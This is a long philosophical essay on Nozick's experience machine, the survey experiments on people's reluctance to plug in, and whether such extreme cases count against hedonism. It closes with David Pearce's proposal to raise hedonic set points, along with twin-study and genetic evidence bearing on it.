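Nozick assumes that people would not plug into the experience machine, and gives three reasons. First, people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. If Ruth wants to cheer Tom up, for example, she would like the experience of doing so only because she wants to do it. Second, people want to be a certain sort of person. Nozick thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in the machine's tank is kind, brave or witty, and he calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine confines people to a world made by other people, and many want to stay open to contact with something deeper. He thinks this is why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some regard as a route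 to a deeper reality and others as small experience machines.

Nozick then imagines machines that would supply what is missing. A "transformation machine" could first make Ruth as kind and brave as she likes, and a "result machine" could produce in the world whatever she would have achieved. All these machines disturb him because they would live people's lives for them.

In Nozick's 1989 version of the experience machine, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machine, and the choice to use it is for life. Nozick doesn't object to a short visit. He asks whether a whole life on the machine would be the best life, or tie for best, on the grounds that all that matters is how a life feels from the inside.

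Smart's electrode operator gets the pleasure of eating without a meal. Nozick's machine also supplies the experience of tasting the meal and talking with a friend across the table, so nobody can refuse it on the grounds that the experience would be thin or monotonous. But it removes contact with reality, so Ruth would lose the real Tom and could do nothing for him. Reading may be an exception, since a person in the tank could presumably read a real book. The machine's experiences needn't be especially pleasant, since Ruth could choose a hard struggle.

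### The reasons people give

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that when the philosopher Dan Weijers asked 79 students whether they would plug into Nozick's 1974 experience machine, only 16 percent said yes. Weijers also asked for their reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34 percent of those who refused had rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would malfunction. Ten percent had added something to it, such as that the machine was scary, and 9 percent thought that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a reason a hedonist could give.

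If we leave out everyone who gave one of these answers, and assume that nobody gave two, about 70 percent of the remaining students still refuse. But people don't always know why they dislike an idea. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, suggests that their intuitions draw on years of experience with computers that crash, whatever they are told to assume. That experience may also have influenced students who wrote about the importance of reality.

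Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) defends hedonism, but he doesn't think distrust of the experience machine explains much about why people refuse to use it. People can imagine trying it first, and he thinks most would still refuse to spend their lives on it. He also isn't persuaded that people refuse only because the last moments before connecting would be horrible. He thinks they would feel that horror because they already wanted more than artificial experiences.

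Some people refuse to plug into the experience machine for other people's sake. In a later survey, one philosopher's reason was that a girlfriend would be sad. Nozick tried to exclude such answers by letting everyone else plug in too, but people may not be able to set their obligations aside on request. These refusals are not evidence against hedonism, because even a utilitarian who cared only about pleasure would stay out if that let her persuade two other people to go in.

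Some philosophers also have trouble accepting the story as Nozick tells it. Nozick says the machine can provide the pleasures of love and friendship, but Ben Bramble objected in 2016 that it could not, because artificial intelligence was too primitive at language and facial expressions. Bramble and Christopher Belshaw also worried that the machine would have to change people's memories so much that the person in the tank might not be the same person who had climbed in.

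### Waking up inside

Adam Kolber suggested in 1994 that philosophers should reverse the question and ask people whether they would leave an experience machine they were already in. Felipe De Brigard published an experiment of this kind in 2010. He asked undergraduates to imagine being told that they had been connected to such a machine by mistake. They could stay and forget what they had been told, or go back to their real lives.

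The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 percent chose reality when they knew nothing about their real lives. Only 13 percent chose it when told that they were really in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, and 50 percent when told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

If people refuse to enter the machine because they value reality, people already inside should choose to leave for the same reason. But far fewer choose to leave than the 84 percent who refused to enter. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Weijers gives the example of experiments in which researchers rewarded students with either a mug or a chocolate bar, chosen at random, and then let them swap. About half should have received the one they liked less, but only about 10 percent swapped. People also tend to value a gain only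 about half as much as avoiding an equal loss. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still attributes the refusals to status quo bias, together with aversion to risk.

Weijers (2018) reports in *Experience Machine Experiments* that each group in the experiment had only 24 students, so the difference between those offered Monaco and those told nothing is one student. Rowland adds that the experiment shifts the bias instead of removing it, because the status quo is now staying in the machine. Leaving also means losing everyone one knows. If Ruth learned that she was in a machine, she might want to stay because her Thursdays with Tom were there, and it isn't obvious that this would be irrational.

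The students who turned down Monaco weren't clearly choosing pleasure either. If people refuse to enter or leave Nozick's machine because they are attached to the familiar, their refusals to enter are poor evidence for pluralism, but that doesn't support hedonism.

Bias may play a part in the prison result, even though almost anyone would want to avoid prison. Buscicchi reports that when the philosophers Hindriks and Douven offered people a machine that would save them from a future of almost entirely unpleasant experiences, only 26 percent said they would enter. People seem much readier to stay in a machine to avoid misery than to enter one, though some of the difference may arise because a prison cell in West Virginia is easier to picture than a life of "unpleasant experiences".

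### Choosing for Boris

Weijers tried to design a fairer test in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). Participants read about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and will forget having chosen. Participants also imagine that they have tried a machine and found it far more enjoyable than real life. Weijers asks them to say what would be best for Boris, assuming that the machine works perfectly and ignoring the effects on his family and on society.

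Boris is a stranger, so people are less attached to his life than to their own, and he is equally used to both options. Of the 82 people Weijers asked, 54.5 percent chose the machine for him, which is too close to half to tell which way most people lean.

Weijers also measured the effect of each change. Removing the practical distractions from Nozick's story raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger raised it by another 12, and dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality raised it by 12 more. So attachment to the familiar seems to matter a good deal, but it explains only part of the difference between this result and the original 16 percent.

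Rowland points out that people who chose the machine for Boris may still value reality but think that the much greater pleasure he gets in the machine matters more. To test this, Rowland gave 81 online workers a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way. Seventy-three chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought that life there would be safer or more pleasant.

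A hedonist should say that it makes no difference which life Boris chooses, but Rowland's form didn't offer that answer. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 gave an explanation like that. Buscicchi has a stronger objection, the "freebie problem". Suppose Ruth is 95 percent sure that hedonism is true. Boris loses no pleasure by choosing reality, and it has a 5 percent chance of doing him some good, so she should choose it for him anyway. Rowland's result therefore shows that few people are certain that reality is worthless, but not how much they think it is worth.

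The two experiments suggest that many people resemble the pluralist who adds goods up. Most choose reality when they lose no pleasure by doing so, but about half give it up for a much more pleasant life. A strong optimizer might persuade more of them by improving the machine further, but it would never persuade a pluralist who thinks that contact with reality is indispensable.

### A pill, and absent friends

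In 2018 Hindriks and Douven compared the experience machine with a pill that people would take every day for the rest of their lives. The pill would make their experiences almost exclusively pleasurable and do no long-term harm to their health. According to Buscicchi, 29 percent of people accepted the machine and 53 percent accepted the pill.

A pill is more familiar than a tank, so distrust of the device should matter less. But Buscicchi observes that the pill also changes what people give up. On the pill, Ruth would still have supper with the real Tom, but she would also feel wonderful at his funeral. The extra 24 points of acceptance could come from trust in pills, the wish to stay in the real world, or both. Still, 47 percent of people refused the pill.

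In 2018, Weijers examined the role of friends and family more closely. He asked 140 American online workers to imagine that in 2062 they could have a permanent place in an experience machine. They would meet no real people there, but would have interesting conversations with enhanced versions of their favourite people. Although he told them to ignore the effects on others, 58 percent said they should stay out. Another 101 people read the same story, except that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own and nobody could contact them any more. Only 32 percent of this group said they should stay out.

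Both groups would have had much the same experiences in the machine, so many in the larger group probably chose to stay out because of particular people. A pluralist can say that these participants valued those relationships for their own sake. A hedonist can say that reality becomes lonelier, and therefore less pleasant, when everyone else has left it.

Weijers found that people who had felt depressed in the past week, or who were interested in virtual reality, were more likely to accept the basic offer. He tested many influences without correcting for multiple comparisons, so these results may be due to chance. But someone whose life is miserable has an obvious reason to enter the machine even if they also value reality.

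### What philosophers say

*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* shows that 1,642 of them answered the question about the experience machine. About 77 percent of those accepted or leaned towards not entering, 13 percent accepted or leaned towards entering, and 10 percent gave another answer. These figures are close to those for Weijers's students.

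The survey asked only "would you enter?", so philosophers who said no were not necessarily rejecting hedonism. One could have refused because of her children, for example. In *Editors' thoughts*, the PhilPapers editors wonder whether they should have asked if entering would be rational.

*The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2018) reports evidence against the idea that philosophers are better than other people at ignoring irrelevant details. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers in the study answered only slightly more consistently than laypeople across different versions of the thought experiment. Among those who chose reality, 46 percent of the philosophers and 39 percent of the laypeople had ignored part of the story or added to it. The many textbooks that present the machine as a refutation of hedonism may also influence philosophers'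 answers.

### From the machine to hedonium

At least three people in ten turned down the machine or the pill in every one of these experiments, except when the alternative was prison. Hedonists therefore go too far when they use results like these to argue that there is no widespread intuition against their theory, an argument Stevenson (2018) describes in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*. Distrust, duty and habit probably explain some of the refusals. But many people still chose reality when Weijers and Rowland told them to set aside practical worries and other people's interests, and most of Rowland's participants explained that reality mattered in itself.

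Many people therefore care about more than their own experience, whether or not they should. Nobody can say exactly how many, because the share choosing reality rose from about 45 percent to 90 percent when Boris would lose no pleasure by choosing it. De Brigard and Weijers also drew their early samples from students at English-speaking universities, who may not be typical of people elsewhere.

The offers in these experiments are also far milder than hedonium. A person in Weijers's machine has goals, feels that she makes her own decisions, sometimes grieves and, as far as she can tell, has friends. Bostrom's simplest minds might have none of this, and they would not have chosen their lives. Boris's choice also affects only one life, not everyone's.

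*The Universal pure pleasure machine: suicide or nirvana?* (Inglis, 2021) appears from its title to concern a case much closer to hedonium than Nozick's machine is. Someone could accept Nozick's machine and still regard pure pleasure as suicide. For example, if Tom had gone into a machine of his own, Ruth might well enter one too so that she could keep having supper with someone who seemed to be him. Hedonium would not include those suppers, and it might not include anyone who remembered being Ruth.

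## Does disagreement in extreme cases show which theory is correct?

Pluralists often treat people's reluctance to enter Nozick's machine, and their horror at hedonium, as evidence against hedonism. Their argument has five steps:

1. In ordinary life hedonism and pluralism recommend the same things, so ordinary cases can't show which is correct.
2. Extreme cases can, because they separate pleasure from friendship, knowledge and freedom.
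3. In those cases, having pleasure without the other goods seems a great loss.
4. If something seems a great loss to people who think about it carefully, it probably is one.
5. So hedonism is probably false.

Pluralists often leave the fourth step unstated, but most of the hedonists' replies are aimed at it.

### Finding a case that separates the theories

The theories sometimes disagree even in ordinary cases that require no new technology. If Tom hides his contempt for Ruth for twenty years, a hedonist has to say that she loses nothing by it.

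Tom's pretence is a more direct test of hedonism than hedonium is, because it deprives Ruth of a friend without changing how much pleasure she feels. If the pretence really makes her worse off, then something besides pleasure is good for her, and hedonism about welfare is false. Hedonium takes away friends but also adds more pleasure than anyone has ever felt, so judging it also requires deciding how much pleasure would make up for the loss, and pluralists disagree about that.

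### What seems to be missing

A life in the machine may lack something without lacking well-being. Silverstein points out that people also judge lives by how admirable they are and by how fully they develop human abilities. If human beings are by nature productive and social, as Marx thought, a person floating in a tank fails to develop those abilities fully, however well her life is going for her. The philosopher James Griffin insists that he prefers contact with reality because it would make his life better for him, not because it would make his life nobler. Silverstein doubts that anyone can separate these judgements so neatly.

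This reply helps only a hedonist about welfare. Someone who ranks whole futures by the pleasure in them can't say that hedonium lacks a different kind of value, because on that view only pleasure makes a future better.

Rawlette (2023), in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, argues that people have good hedonistic reasons to stay out of the machine, because someone inside can't learn about dangers to her future happiness or protect herself from them. Rawlette then supposes that the machine is perfectly safe and looks after everybody better than they could look after themselves. She asks what people who refuse to enter are planning to do, since nobody outside would need their intelligence or help. Ruth could answer that she is planning to have supper with Tom, because she wants his company even if he doesn't need her help.

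Some extreme cases favour the hedonist. Smart imagines a universe whose only inhabitant falsely believes that other people exist and are in agony, and is delighted. He thinks this universe is better than an empty one, and better than one whose inhabitant grieves over the same illusion, because the deluded sadist is happy and has nobody to harm. Moore would have disagreed. Pain is another difficult case for anyone who thinks contact with reality matters a great deal. If a machine put Ruth in unbearable pain, she would hardly care whether her torturer was real. A pluralist can accept both verdicts, since pluralists also count pleasure as good and pain as bad, but anyone who trusts extreme cases has to consider these two along with the others.

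### From what people care about to what is good

Silverstein finds an ambiguity in the word "matters". When Nozick says that something besides our experiences matters to us, he could mean that we care about it or that our lives go better with it. Refusing to enter the experience machine shows only that people care about something besides their experiences.

Even an intrinsic desire that nearly everyone shares can be a poor guide to well-being. Silverstein imagines that tobacco companies add a chemical to cigarettes that makes nearly everybody crave them. Smokers don't enjoy smoking, neglect the rest of their lives, and turn down a cure because all they want is another cigarette. They desire smoking for its own sake, but it is hard to believe that it is good for them.

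The smokers crave cigarettes but may not believe that smoking is worth anything. By contrast, someone who hears about Tom's pretence and thinks that Ruth's life has gone worse than she knows is judging her life. Such judgements can also be wrong, but Silverstein agrees that they provide some evidence, so he needs a specific reason to distrust them in this case.

### Three debunking replies

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief deserves less trust because its cause would have produced it even if it were false. Hedonists have offered at least three such arguments about the value of friendship, knowledge and freedom.

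Silverstein begins with a theory of desire from Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, which holds that people come to want things for their own sake after those things have brought them happiness, as Mill's miser came to love money. In the same way, people learn to want contact with reality because deception often ends in suffering. They would learn to want it even if reality had no value of its own.

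The theory may not cover every desire. Salt-deprived rats wanted intense doses of salt before they had ever enjoyed them, so not all wanting comes from past pleasure. Silverstein says he needs only the more plausible claim that pleasure explains a large part of what people want.

Silverstein then concludes that if all our desires come from happiness, the best explanation is that happiness is the only thing good for its own sake. This doesn't follow. Suppose a teacher gives a boy sweets for learning his multiplication tables. The sweets explain why the boy believes that seven times eight is fifty-six, but his belief isn't about sweets, and it is true. We can trust what he learned because the teacher rewarded only correct answers. To know whether to trust what people have learned about friendship through pleasure, we would need to know whether they felt pleasure for valuing the right things.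 Nobody can check this without relying on some other belief about what is valuable. Silverstein's account therefore gives us a reason to trust the pluralist's intuition less, but it doesn't give us a reason to believe hedonism.

Roger Crisp replies by appealing to the paradox of hedonism. People are happier if they value friendship and achievement for their own sake, so they benefit from believing that these things have intrinsic value, even if the belief is false. This explains well why people care about their friends for their own sake. It is less clear that it explains why they believe friendship has intrinsic value, because Railton's hedonist cares about his friends in this way without holding that belief. Crisp could answer that few people manage this, and that most who love their friends will naturally come to think that friendship is good in itself.

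Smart compares the dislike of sadism to a conditioned dislike of cheese. If someone had given us an electric shock every time we tasted cheese as children, we would find the taste itself disgusting. Similarly, sadists nearly always do harm, so people come to feel that a sadist's pleasure is bad in itself, when they object to its effects. The word "bad" adds to the confusion because it can mean bad in itself or bad in its effects.

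Smart also says that the two kinds of dislike are easy to tell apart when something is sometimes harmful and sometimes useful. That makes his explanation less convincing for illusions than for sadism. People enjoy novels and conjuring tricks, and they are sometimes grateful for a kind lie, so they have plenty of practice telling harmful illusions from harmless ones. His explanation works better for false friends, who usually cause harm in the end.

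### Does the same reasoning count against pleasure?

An argument that discredits the belief that friendship is good by pointing to its origins may also discredit the belief that pleasure is good. Animals that liked sugar and hated injury left more offspring than animals that didn't. Natural selection would therefore have produced creatures that considered pleasure good and pain bad, whether or not they were right. The philosopher Sharon Street, whom Rawlette quotes, holds that the badness of pain depends on the attitude of the creature that feels it. Smart admits that his own approval of utilitarianism could be as much a product of conditioning as other people's disapproval of it.

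Some hedonists answer that they don't have to infer that pleasure is good, because they can observe it. Rawlette imagines a scientist listing every quality in human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, the scientist finds two qualities she can describe only as "good" and "bad". Rawlette thinks these qualities are what people mean by intrinsic goodness and badness. On her view, evolution may have settled which things feel good to us, but it had no influence on whether feeling good is good.

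Rawlette supports this with evidence about pain. After taking morphine or having certain brain operations, some people still feel the sensation of pain but no longer find it bad. Street could say that they have lost only the urge to avoid it. Rawlette thinks they have lost a feeling, because the body can pull away from harm without conscious pain, and newborn babies seem to suffer before they can plan to avoid anything.

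Rawlette also describes the work of Paul Brand, who made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for people whose hands and feet were numb from leprosy. The sensors warned the patients when they were injuring themselves, but the patients carried on. Brand and his colleagues then made the warning painful by sending it to a part of the body that could still feel, and the patients switched it off. She concludes that the brain needs a signal that people both feel and are motivated by.

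This is good evidence that unpleasantness is a real part of experience and not just a tendency to avoid things. It doesn't show that unpleasantness is bad independently of anyone's attitude, because Street would also expect the patients to switch off something they hated.

In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu also relies on introspection, but he starts from moral disagreement. He argues that people disagree so much about morality that many of them must be wrong, so most ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable. He makes an exception for introspection, which he says in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* shows us that pleasure is good, just as it shows us that the sounds we hear have volume. He therefore thinks people should give up all their moral beliefs except that pleasure is good and whatever follows from that, a result he accepts is counterintuitive.

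Sinhababu asks people to doubt, not deny, that friendship has intrinsic value. That is weaker than hedonism as most philosophers define it. It also leaves room for the freebie problem, since someone with his doubts still has a reason to keep a real friend if doing so doesn't reduce their pleasure.

His argument may also undermine itself. If disagreement makes a method unreliable, it should count against introspection too, because philosophers disagree about whether introspection reveals that pleasure is good. In *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), Carlsmith considers the claim that we experience pleasure's goodness as directly as we experience the redness of a red object, so pleasure can't merely seem good. He thinks this is a bad argument for hedonism. Even trained observers of their own experience couldn't agree on whether pleasure was a separate sensation.

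Gloor (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, argues that people can't consistently be confident that objective moral facts exist while being unsure what they are. Sinhababu's argument seems to require both, at least until a person has accepted hedonism. Gloor's main objection is that "pleasure is good" can mean two things. The first is that nothing is wrong with pleasure in itself and that people often come to want it, which hardly anyone disputes. The second is that everyone should try to get as much pleasure as possible and that no experience without it is worth wanting. He thinks introspection can support only the first claim, because it shows what pleasure is like, not how people should treat it throughout their lives. He wouldn't work hard to reach millions of years of happiness if only his own life were at stake, and he doesn't think this is because pleasure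 feels different to him.

We also can't learn by introspection that pleasure is the only good. Friendship isn't a feeling, so introspection can't show whether it has value. To get from "pleasure is good" to hedonism, Sinhababu has to show that every other source of moral belief is unreliable. A pluralist can accept that introspection shows pleasure is good and still trust careful judgement about friendship.

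### Judging cases far from ordinary life

The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that moral intuitions were suited to ordinary cases and gave no reliable guidance about very unusual ones. Silverstein agrees, and thinks people's horror at the experience machine is a sign that their intuitions are working properly, since they learned to fear illusion in a world where illusion hurts them. The machine is also one of the few places where a person who aims directly at happiness will get it. Hare wasn't troubled by strange results in imaginary cases, because nobody would have to act on them. That reason would no longer apply if someone built an optimizer that could make hedonium, because people would have to decide whether to let it.

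On the other hand, an unusual case may be the only way to isolate one factor. A hammer falls faster than a feather in air, but without air resistance, in a vacuum, they fall at the same rate. Physicists trust this result even though a vacuum is unlike everyday conditions, but they can also check that their clocks work in a vacuum. Nobody has found a similar check for moral intuitions.

Judgements about Tom's pretence seem more trustworthy than judgements about hedonium. People have long experience of false friends and unfaithful spouses, and they often talk about whether someone would have been better off not knowing. But they have no experience of a trillion minds, or of bliss a thousand times stronger than any they have felt, and their feelings are unlikely to grow in proportion to such numbers. A mind with no memory or language is also hard to imagine from the inside.

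However, the debunking replies are also stronger in familiar cases. A pretence like Tom's is usually discovered and causes misery, so people may be reacting to a danger that the story has ruled out. The pluralist can remove the danger by making the story stranger, but this also makes it harder for people to judge.

Rawlette objects that people often judge an imagined situation by their own feelings about it, when only the feelings of the people in it count. But pluralists claim that the imagined world lacks friendship and knowledge, which would be true even if everyone who imagined it were delighted.

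Horror at extreme cases may be a poor test of a theory, because it would also rule out most versions of pluralism that are exact enough for an optimizer to follow. Alexander says that any moral rule, followed far enough, will conflict with much of what people mean by morality. A pluralist who adds goods together would give up nearly all friendship for enough pleasure, and one who multiplies them would consider a world of happy, learned hermits worthless because it has no friendship. A vaguer pluralism avoids these results mainly because it doesn't specify what to do.

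### Should feelings test principles, or principles test feelings?

Smart says that in his most utilitarian moods, he rejects the usual practice of testing principles against particular cases. He discusses H. J. McCloskey's example of a sheriff who can prevent a riot that would kill hundreds of people only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the example, nobody will ever find out. Smart isn't happy that utilitarianism implies that the sheriff should frame the man, but he is tempted to say that this is a problem for common opinion, not for utilitarianism.

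Smart reasons that if the purpose of morality is to promote happiness, people should discount any moral feeling that conflicts with this purpose, treating it as a product of their upbringing. He also finds general principles attractive because they are general, and sees no reason to trust feelings about particular cases more than feelings about principles. In science, observations are usually more secure than the theories they test, but Smart doubts that particular moral feelings have the same advantage over general ones.

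But he admits that at other times he feels the opposite and wants to test the principle by how he feels about its results. He suspects this is hard to resolve because it is a conflict between feelings rather than an intellectual puzzle.

A hedonist who takes Smart's first approach will dismiss Ruth's horror at hedonium, because hedonism implies that nothing is wrong with hedonium, while a pluralist who takes the second will reject hedonism because of that horror. Neither of them gives the other a reason to change methods.

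Many philosophers prefer reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for revising principles and particular judgements in light of each other until they fit together. In *Looking Back and Ahead* (2025), Marius Baumann notes that this method tends to produce theories closer to common sense because it gives some weight to what people already believe. That probably favours pluralism, although the method can lead to radical conclusions. For example, a society that practises slavery but believes in human equality must give up one or the other. A hedonist can hope that people will similarly give up their attachment to real friendship once they understand where it came from, but so far most philosophers haven't.

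### Theories that fit the same evidence

Newton's physics and Einstein's predict nearly the same motion for a thrown ball, but their predictions differ for things that move close to the speed of light. Experiments at those speeds favoured Einstein's. Pluralists hope to use extreme cases in a similar way to decide between their theory and hedonism.

Philosophers of science say that evidence underdetermines the choice between two theories when the theories contradict each other but fit the evidence equally well. Sometimes new evidence later settles the choice, but in other cases no possible evidence could. In *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, another chapter of the same book, Baumann argues that moral theories can be underdetermined too. He mainly discusses theories of right action, but the idea also applies to theories of value.

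One of his examples is a political leader who can stop a series of terrorist attacks only by torturing a prisoner. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, may say that this is right. Another philosopher may say that the leader has to do it but still does something wrong. Both give the leader the same advice, but they disagree about why it is good advice.

Another example is closer to Ruth's two advisers. One consequentialist thinks equality is good in itself. A second doesn't, but thinks extra benefits are worth much less to people already well off. Both want to share things out roughly evenly, and they might agree about every choice that anyone actually faces.

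Some philosophers have tried to make this kind of agreement complete by "consequentializing" rival theories. They build whatever a rival theory considers important into their own account of good consequences, so that both theories recommend the same acts in every possible case. A hedonist could do something similar with Feldman's adjusted pleasures, by choosing adjustments that give every life the score it would get from a pluralist who values friendship and knowledge only when people enjoy them. The two would then agree even about Nozick's machine and hedonium. They would still disagree about why Ruth is better off with a real friend, because the pluralist would say that the friendship adds value beyond that of her pleasure, while the hedonist would say that it makes her pleasure more valuable.

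So extreme cases could at most refute the plain kind of hedonism that gives pleasure the same value whatever its source. Baumann similarly concludes that philosophers can't reject a whole tradition of moral theories on the basis of counterexamples alone. They also have to compare the theories in other ways, such as by how simple they are.

Adjusted hedonism does badly in that comparison. Critics have called consequentializing a gimmick, and they say the same of some arguments in the philosophy of science, such as one that creates a rival to any theory by supposing that the theory's laws hold only while somebody is watching. Baumann thinks the moral versions are much less bizarre, but he agrees that modifying a theory to match another's verdicts usually makes it more complicated. Plain hedonism is attractive largely because it is simple, and a hedonist who adds separate adjustments for friendship,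 knowledge and freedom loses most of that advantage.

### If there are facts about value

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, and a hedonist and a pluralist disagree about whether hedonium is better than a world full of friends, at least one of them is mistaken. Their disagreement doesn't show which one, and both could be wrong. There was already a sign of a mistake when they gave Ruth contradictory reasons to keep Tom. The mistake is far more serious in extreme cases, which may also provide new evidence about it, but only if people's intuitions about such cases are reliable.

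Two theories that agreed about every case would present a realist with a different problem. In *Skeptical Repercussions*, Baumann argues that if moral theories agree on what to do and differ only in their explanations, we may not know which explanation is right, and that this is a reason to be sceptical about moral explanations. Baumann compares two responses to this problem in science. The physicist Pierre Duhem thought physics should organise what people observe, not claim to reveal hidden causes. The philosopher W. V. Quine saw no reason to treat things like electrons as fictions just because scientists had introduced them to make sense of their observations.

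Ruth could live comfortably with that kind of scepticism, since she could keep having supper with Tom without deciding whether the friendship is good in itself or only because she enjoys it. But she would have to decide before giving instructions to a strong optimizer, because what it did with Tom would depend on the answer.

Alexander thinks the divergence of moral systems is a problem only for non-realists like himself, since a realist can do whatever is right. But a realist still has to find out what is right. Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that even someone who knows, as a matter of fact, what they ought to do can still face the question of what to do.

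### If value depends on attitudes

Subjectivists think that what is good depends in some way on people's attitudes, which changes how many of the arguments about extreme cases work. If Ruth still rejects hedonium after thinking about it carefully, her attitude is part of what makes hedonium bad by her standards, not just fallible evidence about some independent fact. This makes the step from "seems a great loss" to "is a great loss" much easier. But the argument then shows only that hedonism is wrong about Ruth's values. It gives someone who has thought just as carefully and would welcome hedonium no reason to change their view.

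Smart, who holds a view like this, says that two utilitarians who disagree about the electrode operator may simply have different ultimate attitudes. He hopes to persuade people by appealing to benevolence and clearing up confusions, but accepts that this won't work on everyone.

Debunking arguments also lose much of their force. If there is no independent truth that an attitude could get wrong, the attitude isn't mistaken just because conditioning produced it. A person might still change an attitude after learning where it came from. Someone who discovers that she hates cheese because of childhood shocks may decide to train herself to like it, or she may be happy to go without it.

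Alexander learned morality from ordinary examples, which may not have settled his attitudes enough to determine an answer in extreme cases. His rule is something like "do what all of these systems recommend", and when they recommend opposite things, every option horrifies him. There may then be no fact about which system he accepts.

One reader objected that Alexander couldn't be horrified by these futures unless he had a real moral system that they violated. Another replied that strong immediate reactions differ from considered judgements. A person could be disgusted both by hedonium and by giving up almost all the pleasure it would contain, without having a considered view about which is worse.

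Such a person could form a view by reflecting further or simply by choosing. A third reader refuses to answer questions about cases where every option is repugnant, because they think no morality works in every possible world. They would rather keep the world in a state where people don't have to make such choices.

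## Can gradients of bliss satisfy both hedonists and pluralists?

The British philosopher David Pearce thinks people could have far more pleasure than they do now and still keep their friends, their work and their curiosity. He wants to change the biology of mood so that minds still respond to better and worse events, but only with different degrees of pleasure, which he calls "gradients of bliss". Ruth would still like supper with Tom more than filling in her tax forms, but filling in the forms would feel better than the best supper she has ever had.

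### The abolitionist project

In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) predicted that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would abolish suffering in all sentient life over the next thousand years or so. He expected the world's last unpleasant experience to be precisely datable. According to EA Forum's *David Pearce*, he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Nick Bostrom in 1998. His plan, which he calls the abolitionist project, includes wild animals. He would genetically alter predators so that they no longer killed.

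Pearce thinks political reform can't do this alone, because people drift back to their hedonic set point after good events such as winning the lottery or getting married. He compares the set point to a thermostat, which he wants to turn up rather than remove. One of his early examples was a group of tuberculosis patients in the 1950s who became unusually happy on the drug iproniazid. Pearce reports that most of them had not been depressed before and that the effect didn't wear off. This evidence is anecdotal, and people recovering from tuberculosis have other reasons to be happier, though he doubts that these explain the effect.

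He used to think the project would take centuries. On his website, HedWeb (2026), he now asks whether AI could shorten this to decades by designing combinations of gene variants for lifelong happiness, but he fears that politics will get in the way.

### Moving the scale

In HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), Pearce puts today's feelings on a scale from −10 to +10 and imagines a future civilization whose feelings range from +70 to +100. The simplest version adds 80 to every feeling, which gives a range of +70 to +90. Multiplying each feeling by 1.5 and then adding 85 gives Pearce's wider range.

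| Ruth's experience | Today | Add 80 | Pearce's wider range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supper with Tom | +8 | +88 | +97 |
| A quiet evening alone | +1 | +81 | +86.5 |
| Filling in tax forms | −3 | +77 | +80.5 |
| Tom's funeral | −10 | +70 | +70 |

The order is the same in every column, and gambles keep their order too. A coin toss between supper and tax forms is worth 2.5 to Ruth today, more than a quiet evening at 1. After the shift it is worth 82.5, still more than the quiet evening at 81. If she chooses by comparing how options feel, she will make the same choices as before.

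This stops being true when one of the options is to feel nothing. Having a tooth out without an anaesthetic might be −6 today, so Ruth would rather be unconscious, which is 0. After the shift it is +74, so a hedonist should tell her to stay awake. Choices about length of life also change. Seventy years at an average of +3 total 210, which is more than the 180 from ninety years at +2. With 80 added to each average, the totals are 5,810 and 7,380, so the longer life is better. The new scale preserves Ruth's preferences about how to spend her time, but it makes any extra time, and any extra person, much more valuable to a hedonist.

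### What the biology supports

Pearce's plan requires genes to influence the set point. Researchers estimate the size of this influence by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half. They report it as heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that genetic differences account for.

Bartels (2015), in *Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components*, pooled twin and family studies covering 55,974 people and estimated the heritability of well-being at 36 percent and of satisfaction with life at 32 percent. Individual estimates ranged from 0 to 64 percent. *Genetics, personality and wellbeing* concludes that heritability varies with culture, age and what researchers ask. In *Stability and Change in Wellbeing Throughout Adolescence*, for example, it was about 50 percent in the first two rounds of a survey of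 young people and 26 percent in the third.

A set point is what stays the same as moods change, so the heritability of lasting differences is more relevant. *Swedish Well-Being* cites an estimate of 60 to 70 percent for the part of well-being that is stable over a lifetime. In *Living happily ever after*, de Vries, Middeldorp and Bartels (2026) followed 16,030 members of a Dutch twin register through at least four surveys. They found heritabilities of 46 to 61 percent for never reporting mental health problems, never reporting low well-being, and never reporting either.

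These figures don't fully support Pearce's argument. De Vries and colleagues measured well-being by asking people to rate their lives from 1 to 10, not by asking how they felt. Heritability also describes differences among existing people. Nobody in these studies was at +70, so we can't tell from the twin data whether any combination of genes would put someone there.

Pearce's best example of a naturally high set point is Jo Cameron. Her doctors in Inverness became curious when, at 66, she needed almost no pain relief after a painful hand operation. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019), which does not name her, reports that very hot chilli peppers gave her a "pleasant glow" and describes her as talkative, happy and optimistic. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she had not panicked even in a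 recent car accident.

Cameron has a common genetic variant that weakens FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a molecule that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She is also missing a stretch of about 8,000 DNA letters in a neighbouring gene, which the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained about 70 percent more anandamide than that of four other people. Her son is missing the same stretch but doesn't have the variant, and he is only partly insensitive to pain.

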